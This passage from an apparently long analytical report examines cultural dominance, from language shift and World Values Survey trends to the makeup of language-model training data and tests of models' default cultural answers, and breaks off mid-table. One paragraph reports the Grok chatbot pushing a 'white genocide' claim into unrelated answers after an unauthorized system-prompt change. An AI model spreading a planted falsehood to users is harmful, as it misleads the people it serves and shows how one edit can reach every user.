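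The best predictor of endangerment was the number of first-language speakers, although some languages with only a few hundred, such as Neko in Papua New Guinea, are not endangered, while Domari, with more than a quarter of a million, is. Contact with other languages did not increase the risk. Languages that bordered on more local languages were less endangered on average, and languages on islands or in rough terrain were no safer. Many communities speak their neighbors' languages without giving up their own. In Abrams and Strogatz's equation, by contrast, two languages of equal status cannot share a population for long, because whichever gains more speakers by chance eventually replaces the other.

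Greater road density and more years of schooling both predicted language endangerment. National income, life expectancy and urban growth did not, so Bromham and colleagues doubt that roads and schools merely stand in for economic development. They suggest that roads connect remote villages with towns, commerce and central government, and that people leave for work while outsiders move in. Schools can have a similar effect when they teach only in the national language. Laws that provide for teaching in minority languages made no measurable difference, perhaps because they often go unenforced or have other aims. The American Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for instance, used children's home languages mainly to help them move to English.

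These are correlations, and the best model explained only 34 percent of the variation in endangerment. The schooling figures are national averages, so they cannot show whether the children who spent longest in school are the ones who lost the language, although Bromham and colleagues cite a remote Aboriginal community in northern Australia where more schooling went with less use of the local language. The researchers had no global data on massacres, the removal of children from their parents or punishment for speaking a language, so some present-day predictors may reflect past violence.

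Bromham and colleagues base their forecast mainly on the ages of speakers. A language that only adults speak will lose its last first-language speakers when those adults die, unless someone teaches it to children. They expect at least 1,500 languages, about a fifth of the world's total, to lose their last first-language speakers by 2100 without intervention. Abrams and Strogatz had opened their paper with an estimate that 90 percent of languages would disappear with the current generation. The newer figure is more credible, but it may be too low because it assumes that children will keep learning every language that is now passed on normally.

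### How strong a case language shift makes

Language shift is stronger evidence for the effect claim than anything in the television studies. When the descendants of Gaelic speakers know only English, a practice that runs through their whole lives has changed, and researchers can see this without interpreting questionnaires. The shift is also hard to reverse, because a family that wants its old language back needs other people to speak it with.

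The spread of English as a second language is not language shift, because its speakers keep their first language. An engineer in Kuala Lumpur may write reports in English and still speak Malay at home. People who borrow words from films or from a language model's answers also keep their own language. English has replaced other languages mainly where English speakers settled. Elsewhere the language that takes over is often a national one, such as Chinese in Taiwan or Spanish in Peru, so many cases fit Young's idea of dominance within a country better than Schiller's idea of dominance from abroad. Bromham and colleagues tested whether having English or another world language as an official language predicted endangerment, and it was not among the five predictors that held up consistently.

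Language shift is also weak evidence of a change in beliefs. A people can keep a strong identity, and perhaps much of its outlook, after changing its language. Beltrán's definition of cultural imperialism would require evidence that the new language brought a new way of life, but the roads, schools and jobs that came with it could have done so on their own.

Yang and colleagues found no difference in status between French and English in Montreal or between Catalan and Spanish in Catalonia. They attribute this to language laws, including the 1977 charter that made French Quebec's only official language. Quebec and Catalonia both had governments with authority over their schools. Few speakers of endangered languages have such a government.

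## Surveys of whether national values are converging

A society can change its language and keep its beliefs, so a census of languages cannot show whether it has adopted another society's beliefs. Researchers have to survey beliefs in many countries over a long time. If foreign media and institutions had remade other societies, answers from different countries should be growing more alike.

### The World Values Survey and its map

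Most of this work relies on the World Values Survey, which the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded. It has run since 1981 and has covered more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. Researchers interview a new sample of adults in each wave, which lasts several years, so the results show how a country changes but not how any one person does.

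Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes. *Inglehart’s values* gives the ten questions behind it.

| Axis | What the survey asks |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | How important God is in your life; whether abortion can be justified; how proud you are of your nationality; whether more respect for authority would be good; whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination |
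| Survival to self-expression | How happy you are; whether you have signed a petition or might; whether homosexuality can be justified; whether most people can be trusted; whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government |

The two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on these questions. Happiness and petitions share an axis because countries that score high on one tend to score high on the other, even though the two subjects have little in common.

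The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries have kept very stable relative positions since the early 1980s, while populations that became richer and better educated moved toward the secular and self-expressive corner of the map. The announcement calls this an "emancipatory moral progression." The phrase is a judgment as well as a finding, since the rich societies of northern Europe were already closest to that corner. Young objected to treating one group's experience as the standard for everyone, and her objection applies here even if values did shift in that direction.

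Countries can also move in the same direction without converging. If one country's score rises from 60 to 80 and another's from 20 to 40, the gap is still 40 points. *Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) found that individualism had risen in most of the 78 countries studied, but differences between countries remained sizable.

### Limits of the answers

The same word may mean different things in different places. Joho the Blog's *Pippa Norris on cultural convergence* (2009) reports a talk that year by Norris, a Harvard political scientist who works with the survey. When a listener brought up the different categories of trust, Norris asked whether trust is the same in Nigeria and Sweden. She granted that there are many categories, but said that a strong pattern in the data means something is happening. That is a reason to take the answers seriously, but it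 doesn't show that two countries' scores measure the same attitude. Comparisons over time suffer less from this problem, because if a translation adds ten points to one country's score in every wave, the change between waves is unaffected.

People also describe themselves generously in surveys. In the 2025 Greek survey, 92 percent of respondents said they always or usually vote, although turnout in the June 2023 national election was 53 percent. Some answers also reflect recent events more than deep values. diaNEOsis, the research organization that ran the survey, reports in *World Values Survey* (2026) that trust in the European Union had risen 25 points since 2017, probably because Greece's debt crisis had faded.

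National averages hide differences between groups within a country. Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel, in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, compared 85 ethnic and language groups and concluded that development is making the peoples within African countries more alike. A smaller group could lose its distinct values this way while the national average hardly changed. Survey samples can also miss such groups, particularly indigenous ones.

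### Open and closed countries

In *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2009), Norris and Inglehart used the survey to test whether foreign media wore down local values in 90 societies between 1981 and 2007. They argued that foreign media must get past four barriers, or "firewalls," to change a country's values. The country must import the material, the government must tolerate free media, people must be able to afford access, and they must accept ideas that may conflict with what their families taught them.

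Norris and Inglehart built an index of countries' openness from global ties, media freedom and access to media. Denmark, Estonia and Switzerland scored high, and Burma, Iran and Syria scored low. Within each country, people who regularly followed the news trusted outsiders more, were less religious, and had more liberal views on sex and the family than people who did not, holding age, education and other characteristics constant. *Book review* (Schäfer, 2010) reports that most of these links were stronger in the open countries. In 11 countries surveyed between 1981 and 2005, Norris and Inglehart found that values changed everywhere, but large differences remained between more open and less open societies. In *Cultural Convergence over Time?*, a chapter of their book, they call the convergence thesis "deeply flawed."

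Three of their four barriers limit exposure, however. A village without access to Hollywood films has not shown that it can resist them, and its values may change once it gets access. Only the fourth barrier bears on whether exposure changes values. Schiller would also have expected the links between media use and values to be stronger in open countries. One result does count against him, since the more open societies were less enthusiastic about free markets than the closed ones, although news users were more enthusiastic than other people in the same country.

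The measure of media use was crude, since respondents said whether they used newspapers, broadcast news and other sources to learn about their country and the world, but not for how long or whether any of it was foreign. Schäfer adds that Norris and Inglehart never established what values the media advocated, and that people who are already curious and tolerant may follow the news more. The test also left out entertainment, which was the main worry about *Dallas*. Zuckerman (2009), in *Pippa Norris on globalization and communication*, also doubted the trade figures, because children in isolated African villages were watching pirated American DVDs on a television powered by a car battery.

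### Four decades of the same forty questions

In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured convergence using survey answers collected from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Of the survey's 1,011 questions, they kept 40 about values that appeared in all of the first seven waves. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how widely the countries are spread. For example, three countries with averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.1, which doubles if the averages move to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

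The spread between countries' answers grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It rose by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent on prostitution, 61 percent on euthanasia and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. These four questions and those on divorce, suicide and abortion were the seven on which countries drew apart most. On these seven, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

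Their examples show how differently a gap can behave.

| Question | One country | The other | Gap at first | Gap at last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | Australia, 39% to 18% | Pakistan, 32% to 49% | 7 points | 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, 0.45 to 0.74 | Pakistan, 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, 0.49 to 0.74 | Hong Kong, 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
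| Children should learn responsibility | Canada, 53% to 47% | Hong Kong, 19% to 52% | 34 points | 5 points |

Obedience was the only question on which Canada and Hong Kong moved apart by changing in opposite directions. Both became more accepting of homosexuality, each by about half its starting score, and the gap widened because Canada started higher. On responsibility, Hong Kong overtook Canada and the two ended up much closer than they began, although Jackson and Medvedev present these answers as a sign that growing wealth affects regions differently.

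The average country's distance from the world median grew only slightly, by about 0.003 per wave, or 0.02 over the whole period, which is less than a fifth of a point on a question with answers from 1 to 10. New countries joining the survey do not explain the growth, since it also appeared among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves. The growth has slowed. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not move further apart in the 2010s.

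Rich countries had the most distinctive values. Inequality, political rights and an index of globalization did not predict distinctiveness. With wealth and these other factors held constant, the divergence over time disappeared, so it may have come from countries growing richer. But wealth was associated with distinctive values in Europe and not in Asia or Africa, which is evidence against the theory that prosperity produces the same tolerant outlook everywhere.

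Nearby countries also became more alike relative to distant ones. The strength of the relationship between proximity and similarity rose from 0.13 in the third wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values are converging within regions. These figures alone do not prove that, because nearby countries would also become relatively more alike if their whole region moved away from others. Better evidence comes from the European Union, whose members' values grew more similar between 1992 and 2011 while diverging from those of other European countries.

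Cowen expected food and music to become more varied within countries and less varied between them. The surveys show values becoming more varied between countries, with no general trend in disagreement within them.

An earlier study, *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (Kaasa and Minkov, 2020), gave a different impression. It compared 18 countries in the 1990s and the 2010s and found a shift toward the traits of rich Western countries. Both results can be true if Western countries were changing in the same direction but faster.

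The divergence may also reverse with time. Suppose 10 percent of people in each of ten countries accept divorce. If acceptance rises to 80 percent in five of them, a wide gap opens between the two groups, but it closes if the other five follow a generation later. A survey that ended before then would show only divergence. The slowdown in divergence since the 2000s fits this account, but it also fits a lasting split, and the flat averages in Asia and Africa over four decades favor a lasting split.

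The eighth wave, which began in 2024, should help decide between the two. Greece has published its results, but the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) schedules the joint European fieldwork for 2026 and 2027, so nobody can yet repeat the test on a complete wave.

### How goods and words can converge while values do not

In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026), the psychologist Thomas Talhelm accepts that values are diverging and puts the rise in spread across all 40 questions at 28 percent. He suggests that money and technology give people the means to act on what they already value, so societies that began with different values may grow further apart as they get richer.

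For example, two towns might both get smartphones, but people in one use them mostly to follow preachers and people in the other mostly to find dates. A count of phones would show that the towns have converged, while a survey of religious belief might show that they have diverged.

Talhelm expects convergence in behavior that depends directly on money. Living alone takes an income, and divorce is easier for someone with a separate bank account, so both tend to become more common as countries develop. Belief in God does not depend on money in this way. Vocabulary can also spread without the beliefs of the people it came from. He estimates that about 4 percent of Japanese words come from English, while far less than 1 percent of English words come from Japanese. The influence is clearly one-way, but Japanese speakers can use an English word for a computer without adopting an English view of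 the family.

His own evidence from China fits this division poorly. He scored how collectivist each province was from census figures such as the share of people living alone or in three-generation households. The correlation between those scores and a history of rice farming, which required neighbors to cooperate on irrigation, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. By his rule, modernization should make household arrangements more alike. With only about thirty provinces, though, the rise could easily be chance.

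The seed explanation is plausible but too flexible as it stands, because it can explain convergence as modernization overriding the seed and divergence as modernization helping it grow. Talhelm acknowledges that the explanation needs to predict in advance which will happen.

### Why a national trend cannot isolate foreign influence

Over the four decades of the survey, most countries became richer, more urban and better schooled while also receiving more foreign media. A national average reflects all of these changes together. Hong Kong also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, and governments elsewhere promoted national or religious identity. No country went without foreign media over this period, so the survey has no comparison group like the valley around Dresden.

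*Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity* (Bonikowski, 2010) compared pairs of countries, using data on 19 countries over ten years, and found that pairs with closer contact through trade, alliances and phone calls had more similar values. But countries that already think alike may also trade and ally more readily, so the comparison does not show that contact made their values more similar.

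Divergence also does not prove that foreign media had no influence. Suppose the gap between two countries on some question grows from 20 points to 30. Without foreign television it might have grown to 40, which would mean that television slowed the divergence. Or it might have stayed at 20, which would mean that television widened the gap, perhaps because viewers disliked what they saw and turned back to their own traditions, as Croats who listened to Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs. The survey would show a 30-point gap in both cases.

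## Who builds language models and what text they learn from

Researchers could test the supply claim for television by counting the foreign programs on a schedule. A language model writes a new answer each time, so researchers have to examine the text it learned from, the people who rated its answers and the instructions its maker wrote.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of words, mostly from the web, and learns to predict which word comes next. In post-training, developers train it on example conversations and then adjust it toward the kind of answer that raters prefer.

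### The languages of the training text

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers but few pages. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Takase and Honda sampled it for *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) and found that 43 percent of the documents were in English.

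Training sets are far more English than that. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite shares of about 93 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and nearly 90 percent for Anthropic's Claude 2, both now old models. Few developers publish such figures, so Takase and Honda estimated them. They had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt and identified each passage's language, assuming that an unprompted model uses languages in roughly the same proportions as its training text.

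| Text | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 (Meta), published | 89.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta), estimated | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 (Google), estimated | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba), estimated | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Takase and Honda tested the method on Llama 2, and it ranked the languages in nearly the same order as Meta's published figures. This supports the order more than the exact percentages. But an error of a few points is too small to explain why Russian, the second most common language in Common Crawl, makes up hardly more than 1 percent of any of these mixes.

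Even a language with many speakers can have very little text in the collections used to train models. The multilingual web collection mC4 holds 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but its text in mC4 would fill only a handful of novels.

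The English is also mostly American. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining collections. Where the two differ in spelling, the American form's share of uses ranged from 73 percent in Wikipedia to 87 percent in a collection of books. Some American majority is expected, since the United States has about five times Britain's population. But schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions, so the American share is still larger than the number of people who write that way would explain.

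### What the filters discard

Developers discard most of the text they collect. The best-documented case is C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Dodge, Sap and colleagues audited in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Its filters reduced 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. The largest source was Google's patent site, and Wikipedia and *The New York Times* were also near the top.

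Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of the sampled pages. India hosted about 3 percent as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each hosted 0.1 percent as many or fewer, though all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably understate the writing from poorer countries, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American server.

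One filter dropped every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms originally compiled for a search engine's suggestions. About 31 percent of the pages it removed were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. It removed 42 percent of the pages that a dialect classifier labeled African American English and 32 percent of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent of those labeled White-aligned. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough.

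Most of the shortage of African American English, however, came from the web itself or from earlier filters. The dialect made up 0.07 percent of the pages left after the word-list filter, and restoring everything that filter had removed would have raised this to only about 0.11 percent.

Some newer developers try to include more text in languages other than English. The most fully documented example is Apertus, a model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing center. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they used 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages and gave about 40 percent of the mix to languages other than English. English still dominated the remaining 60 percent. They left out sites whose owners had opted out of AI training. For languages with a quality filter, they kept the highest-scoring third of the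 pages at first and later the top tenth. For the other languages, they took a random sample.

### Example answers and the people who rate them

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, and developers choose it more deliberately. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined how much post-training text concerns any particular culture. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets and released the labels as CultureMarkers. An item counted as cultural if it involved, for example, a holiday, a local dish, a rule of manners or a stereotype.

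| Dataset | Use in training | Cultural items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text in many languages | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Example instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Rated answers | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Example instructions from a multilingual community | 68% |

The share of text with cultural material is far lower in all three widely used post-training sets than in the web text, though it does not fall at every stage, since it is higher in the rated answers than in the example instructions. Much of the gap comes from differences in subject, since about 42 percent of the labeled Dolci items are mathematics. The share is also lower within subjects, and in the humanities and arts it is 88 percent for web pages and 49 percent for Dolci items.

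Some of that drop may come from the method. Sahu and colleagues labeled whole web pages but only the user's side of each conversation, and a long page is more likely to contain a cultural reference than a short request. The labels are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labeling model's agreement with the majority of human reviewers ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, and the reviewers agreed with each other about as poorly. These problems are too small to explain a fall from 65 percent to 0.8 percent, but they make the differences between the middle figures hard to interpret.

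India was the most common place in the cultural items of both CulturaX and Dolci. In CulturaX this is partly because Sahu and colleagues sampled the same number of pages from each language other than English, which gave Indian languages far more weight than they have in real training. Among the cultural items in English with an identifiable location, 18 percent concerned the United States and 8 percent India.

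Developers also pay people to rank a model's answers, but there is little early data on who these people were. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, reports on 21 raters, of whom 45 percent were American and 30 percent Filipino. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a survey answered by 19 raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American.

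The raters' nationality is a poor guide to whose taste their ratings reflect. OpenAI chose raters, including those from Bangladesh, partly for how closely their rankings and their judgments of sensitive text matched those of its own researchers, with a loose cutoff of 75 percent agreement. Its instructions did ask raters to consider readers abroad, for instance by not assuming that "football" means the American game.

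*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an attempt to do the reverse, in which researchers told 3,603 raters living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to follow their own opinions. The researchers found that recruiting more widely was not enough, because even answers from several models were so alike that people with different values had little to choose between.

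Models now do much of this work. Five models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families wrote many of the candidate answers for Apertus, and a scoring model built on Llama rated the answers on uncontroversial topics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed examples that mentioned other AI companies by name, so that Apertus would not copy their style or misstate its origin. But filtering by name cannot detect typical phrasing or ways of giving advice, so Apertus, a Swiss model, may have learned some of these from American and Chinese models.

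### Written rules and the system prompt

Many developers also write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Apertus's developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and decision by consensus. They applied it to questions on which people's values differ. Qwen 3 scored each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter, and the training favored high-scoring answers.

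The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. On average, 97 percent of those who took a side on an article thought that chatbots should follow it. This is good evidence that the charter is acceptable in Switzerland, but weak evidence that it is distinctively Swiss. Its articles cover such things as preventing harm and using verified facts, and people in Brazil or Japan, who were not surveyed, might well approve of them too. Choosing which questions the charter should govern also took judgment. When volunteers sorted a sample of questions into controversial and uncontroversial ones, they were unanimous on only 52 percent.

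The system prompt is the easiest thing for a company to change. It is a block of instructions that the company places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The prompt that the Swiss developers recommend for Apertus includes a summary of the charter. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and told users that it had instructions to accept the claim as real. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt.

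In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) takes the episode as evidence that the owners of these systems have great power over what people read. He also thinks it shows how hard it is to change the outlook a model absorbs from its training text, since Musk's engineers probably wouldn't use such a clumsy method if a subtler one worked. The first point is sound, because one edit reached every user at once. The second is partly a guess, because he assumes the engineers had already tried subtler methods.

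### Who makes the models

American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies are their closest rivals. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, were Chinese, but they were some months behind the best closed American models. The open-weight models that Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared with the pretrained Apertus all came from Meta, OpenAI or Alibaba.

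If Takase and Honda's estimate is right, Qwen 3, a Chinese model, learned from about three times as much English as Chinese text. The rise of Chinese models therefore weakens American companies' hold on the supply of models but does much less to reduce the dominance of English in training text. Brazilian television similarly replaced American programs while keeping the American commercial model.

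Several governments and regional groups have started their own language model projects. AI Singapore's SEA-LION models serve the languages of Southeast Asia, Chile's national AI center coordinates Latam-GPT with partners in other Latin American countries, and in 2025 India's government chose the company Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages. Training from scratch is expensive, so developers often download an American or Chinese model and continue its training on local text, as AI Singapore has done for recent versions of SEA-LION.

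Takase and Honda tested how well this shortcut works for Japanese. On one test of knowledge about Japan, a small Llama model scored 27.5. A version trained on 210 billion more tokens of Japanese text scored 65.5, and a model less than half its size, which a Japanese company had trained from scratch, scored 68.2. Across the models they compared, scores on general tests such as mathematics rose with the total amount of computing used in training, but knowledge of Japan rose only with the amount used on Japanese text. This trend explains only a little over half of the variation. If it holds for other languages, a country that adapts a foreign model gets mathematical ability with almost no training of its own, but to get knowledge of its culture it needs as much training on text in its own language as a model built from scratch would. A country whose language has little text may be unable to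 get that knowledge at all.

Training on a larger share of foreign-language text does not guarantee local knowledge. On a set of questions about Switzerland, the large pretrained version of Apertus got 60 percent right, while Llama and Qwen models of similar size got 69 and 73 percent. Apertus may lack some of this knowledge because its training data left out sites that had opted out.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, works on a much smaller scale. According to Zuckerman, it wanted to make three decades of radio recordings searchable, and its staff first explained the technology to Māori elders and got their consent. In ten days, 2,500 people recorded 300 hours of speech, helped by a contest between canoe-racing teams to read the most phrases. The resulting program transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy, and a language-learning app uses it to check pronunciation. It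 is not a language model, and Zuckerman thinks the recordings are probably too few to train a large one with present methods. Still, the community decided what went into the data and what the tool was for, a choice that speakers of most small languages have not had.

### When models learn from text that models wrote

C4 already contained machine-generated text in 2019. Google's patent site automatically translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require another language.

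The amount of AI-generated text online has since grown sharply. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a study by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, which found AI-generated material in 74 percent of newly published pages. It also cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the text on the active web is synthetic. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) treats the 74 percent as a projection and reports that AI text in top search results roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. The Ahrefs figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes pages that a person mostly wrote, even if only one paragraph came from AI.

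If a model learns from its own output, it can lose whatever is rare, a process that researchers call model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 73 percent chance that at least one number will not come up. If you then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, the missing number can never come up again. A custom that appears on one web page in a million could disappear in the same way, because a random sample of a million pages has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A custom that appears on one page in ten is safe. The process would therefore affect small cultures first, even if nobody was prejudiced against them.

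Experiments have confirmed that models collapse when each generation learns from the output of the one before. Commercial developers, however, can keep the human text they already have and filter what they add. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys the research, cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt a model's improvement, but also an argument that many of the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic training setups. The experiments measure the overall loss of variety, so they cannot show which customs or values would disappear from the models people use.

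Zuckerman worries that moderation could create a second feedback loop. Meta detects hate speech with a multilingual model, which is weaker in languages with little text online. If it wrongly deletes ordinary posts in Burmese, the next model will have less Burmese to learn from and may make more mistakes. He uses this to argue that AI could lock in the values of the cultures that already dominate the web. The mechanism is plausible, but he gives no figures for how many posts the system wrongly removes or how much losing them affects later models.

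## Tests of the culture models assume when none is named

Researchers cannot determine from the makeup of the training text how a model will answer someone who writes in Arabic or Korean, so they ask it questions whose answers differ by country without naming a country. The response is the model's default answer. For example, someone in Cairo who asks in Arabic for a list of public holidays will expect the two Eids. If the list includes Thanksgiving, the model has defaulted to an American holiday. Like counts of programs on a schedule, these tests provide evidence about the supply claim.

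### Ten holidays in eleven languages

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, brought the term cultural dominance into research on language models. They took it from historians' work on Gramsci and defined it as one culture's influence over the beliefs, values and behavior of others. Their tests are narrower than this definition because they examined only what the models wrote.

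They asked three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, to list ten each of public holidays, songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, historical events and mountains. They made each request in English and ten other languages. The wording was plain and named no country, because most users know nothing about writing prompts.

Each list received an In-Culture Score from 0 to 10, with one point for each item that Wikipedia ties to the culture of the question's language. Thanksgiving earns a point only in English, because it is a national holiday in the United States, Canada, Liberia and two Caribbean states, all of which have English as an official language. New Year's Day earns a point in all eleven languages.

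| Item in the Arabic list | Does it earn a point? |
|---|---|
| New Year's Day | Yes, as in every language |
| Eid al-Fitr | Yes |
| Eid al-Adha | Yes |
| Labor Day, May 1 | Arguably: Egypt and Morocco observe it |
| "National Independence Day," no date | Arguably: many Arab countries have one |
| Christmas, December 25 | Arguably: a public holiday in Lebanon and Jordan |
| Easter | Arguably: a public holiday in Lebanon |
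| Valentine's Day | No |
| Independence Day, July 4 | No, it is American |
| Thanksgiving, fourth Thursday of November | No |

The published score of 4 can include only one of the four arguable items, but someone who applied the rule literally could count all four and give the list a 7. The English list scored 7, and it contained Diwali and Lunar New Year, which are public holidays in Singapore, where English is an official language. If those two items lost points, as seems likely, the scoring treated English culture as roughly that of Britain and the United States.

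The overall results are poor however the rule is read. Across all eight topics, ChatGPT averaged 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. The holidays it listed in Chinese included St. Patrick's Day, Halloween and the Fourth of July. For songs, it scored 10 in English and 0 in each of the nine other languages for which Wang and colleagues list separate scores.

They also concluded that the problem was getting worse, because the average score outside English fell from 3.1 for the older text-davinci-003 to 1.2 for the newer GPT-4. Most of the drop from text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT came from Chinese (7.0 to 1.0), Korean (5.9 to 0.6) and Japanese (3.3 to 0.5). Arabic and Russian, which already scored low, stayed at 0.9 and 1.8.

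The study didn't compare these lists with lists made by people. An American holiday in an Arabic list is a mistake, but a Jordanian asked for ten films might well name some from Hollywood. The right score for films or songs is therefore probably below 10, but surely above 0, because listeners in most countries strongly favored domestic music on the charts.

### ChatGPT's answers about values

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 18 statements based on the World Values Survey and 36 from a political quiz, the Political Coordinates Test. They ran the tests in English, Chinese, Russian, Indonesian, Hindi and Arabic. They used the answers to place each model on a two-axis map and measured its distance from the positions of human populations.

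On the values map, ChatGPT's answers in the five languages other than English were on average 0.39 from the local human reference and 0.10 from the English one. For the statement that homosexuality is never justifiable, the human reference was "agree" in Arabic and "disagree" in English, but ChatGPT strongly disagreed in English, Chinese and Arabic. It was more permissive than the English-speaking public, which suggests that its answers reflect OpenAI's post-training choices as well as the amount of English in the training text.

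The political quiz gave a weaker result. ChatGPT's average distance was 0.25 from the local reference and 0.20 from the English one, but in Hindi and Indonesian it was closer to the local population.

### Two remedies

The cheaper remedy is cultural prompting, or telling a model which country or culture to answer for. When Wang and colleagues put "In the culture of" and the name of the language before each request, ChatGPT's average for languages other than English rose from 1.4 to 9.9. The model had evidently learned about these holidays and songs but rarely mentioned them without the added phrase. With a vaguer instruction to consider the culture associated with the language of the question, the average was 1.1, and ChatGPT tended to reply that it had no specific culture.

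A list with a high In-Culture Score can still contain errors. With the better prompt, ChatGPT's Chinese public holidays included the Lantern Festival, Qixi, the Double Ninth Festival and the Winter Solstice. People in China observe all four, but none is a public holiday on the mainland, and the list left out May 1, which is a public holiday there. Cultural prompting also had less effect on answers about values. It cut their average distance from the local reference to 0.24, but they were still closer to the English reference, at 0.12.

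The more expensive remedy is to train on more text in other languages. Wang and colleagues tested ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu trained on comparable amounts of English and Chinese text. On Chinese questions, ERNIE scored 7.6 and GPT-4 scored 1.8. On English questions, ERNIE scored 6.0 and GPT-4 scored 7.5, so ERNIE's gain in Chinese came with the loss of some English content. On the values map, ERNIE's Chinese answers were 0.24 from the Chinese reference, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4's.

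Baidu also wrote ERNIE's example answers and built it for Chinese customers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of everything else Baidu did. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureScope*, give a reason to doubt the effect of the training text. They tested what models know about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures and concluded that multilingual training text does not necessarily improve that knowledge. GPT-4o got 88 percent of questions about Spanish-speaking cultures right in English and 76 percent in Spanish. But they built the English and Spanish question sets separately, so the Spanish set may have been harder.

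### Newer models and the American answer

OpenAI has since replaced the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (*Location Not Found*, 2026) tested 32 later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They wrote 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age or the first president, and asked them in 12 languages without naming a country.

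Some American answers are also right elsewhere. For example, the drinking age is also 21 in Indonesia. To account for this, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated how often the American answer would be correct by coincidence in the countries where people speak each language. The figure was 26 percent, but the models gave the American answer in 50 percent of their replies in languages other than English. The gap between the two rates ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, a model from Abu Dhabi, to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

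The 24-point average lumps together quite different failures.

| What the model did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
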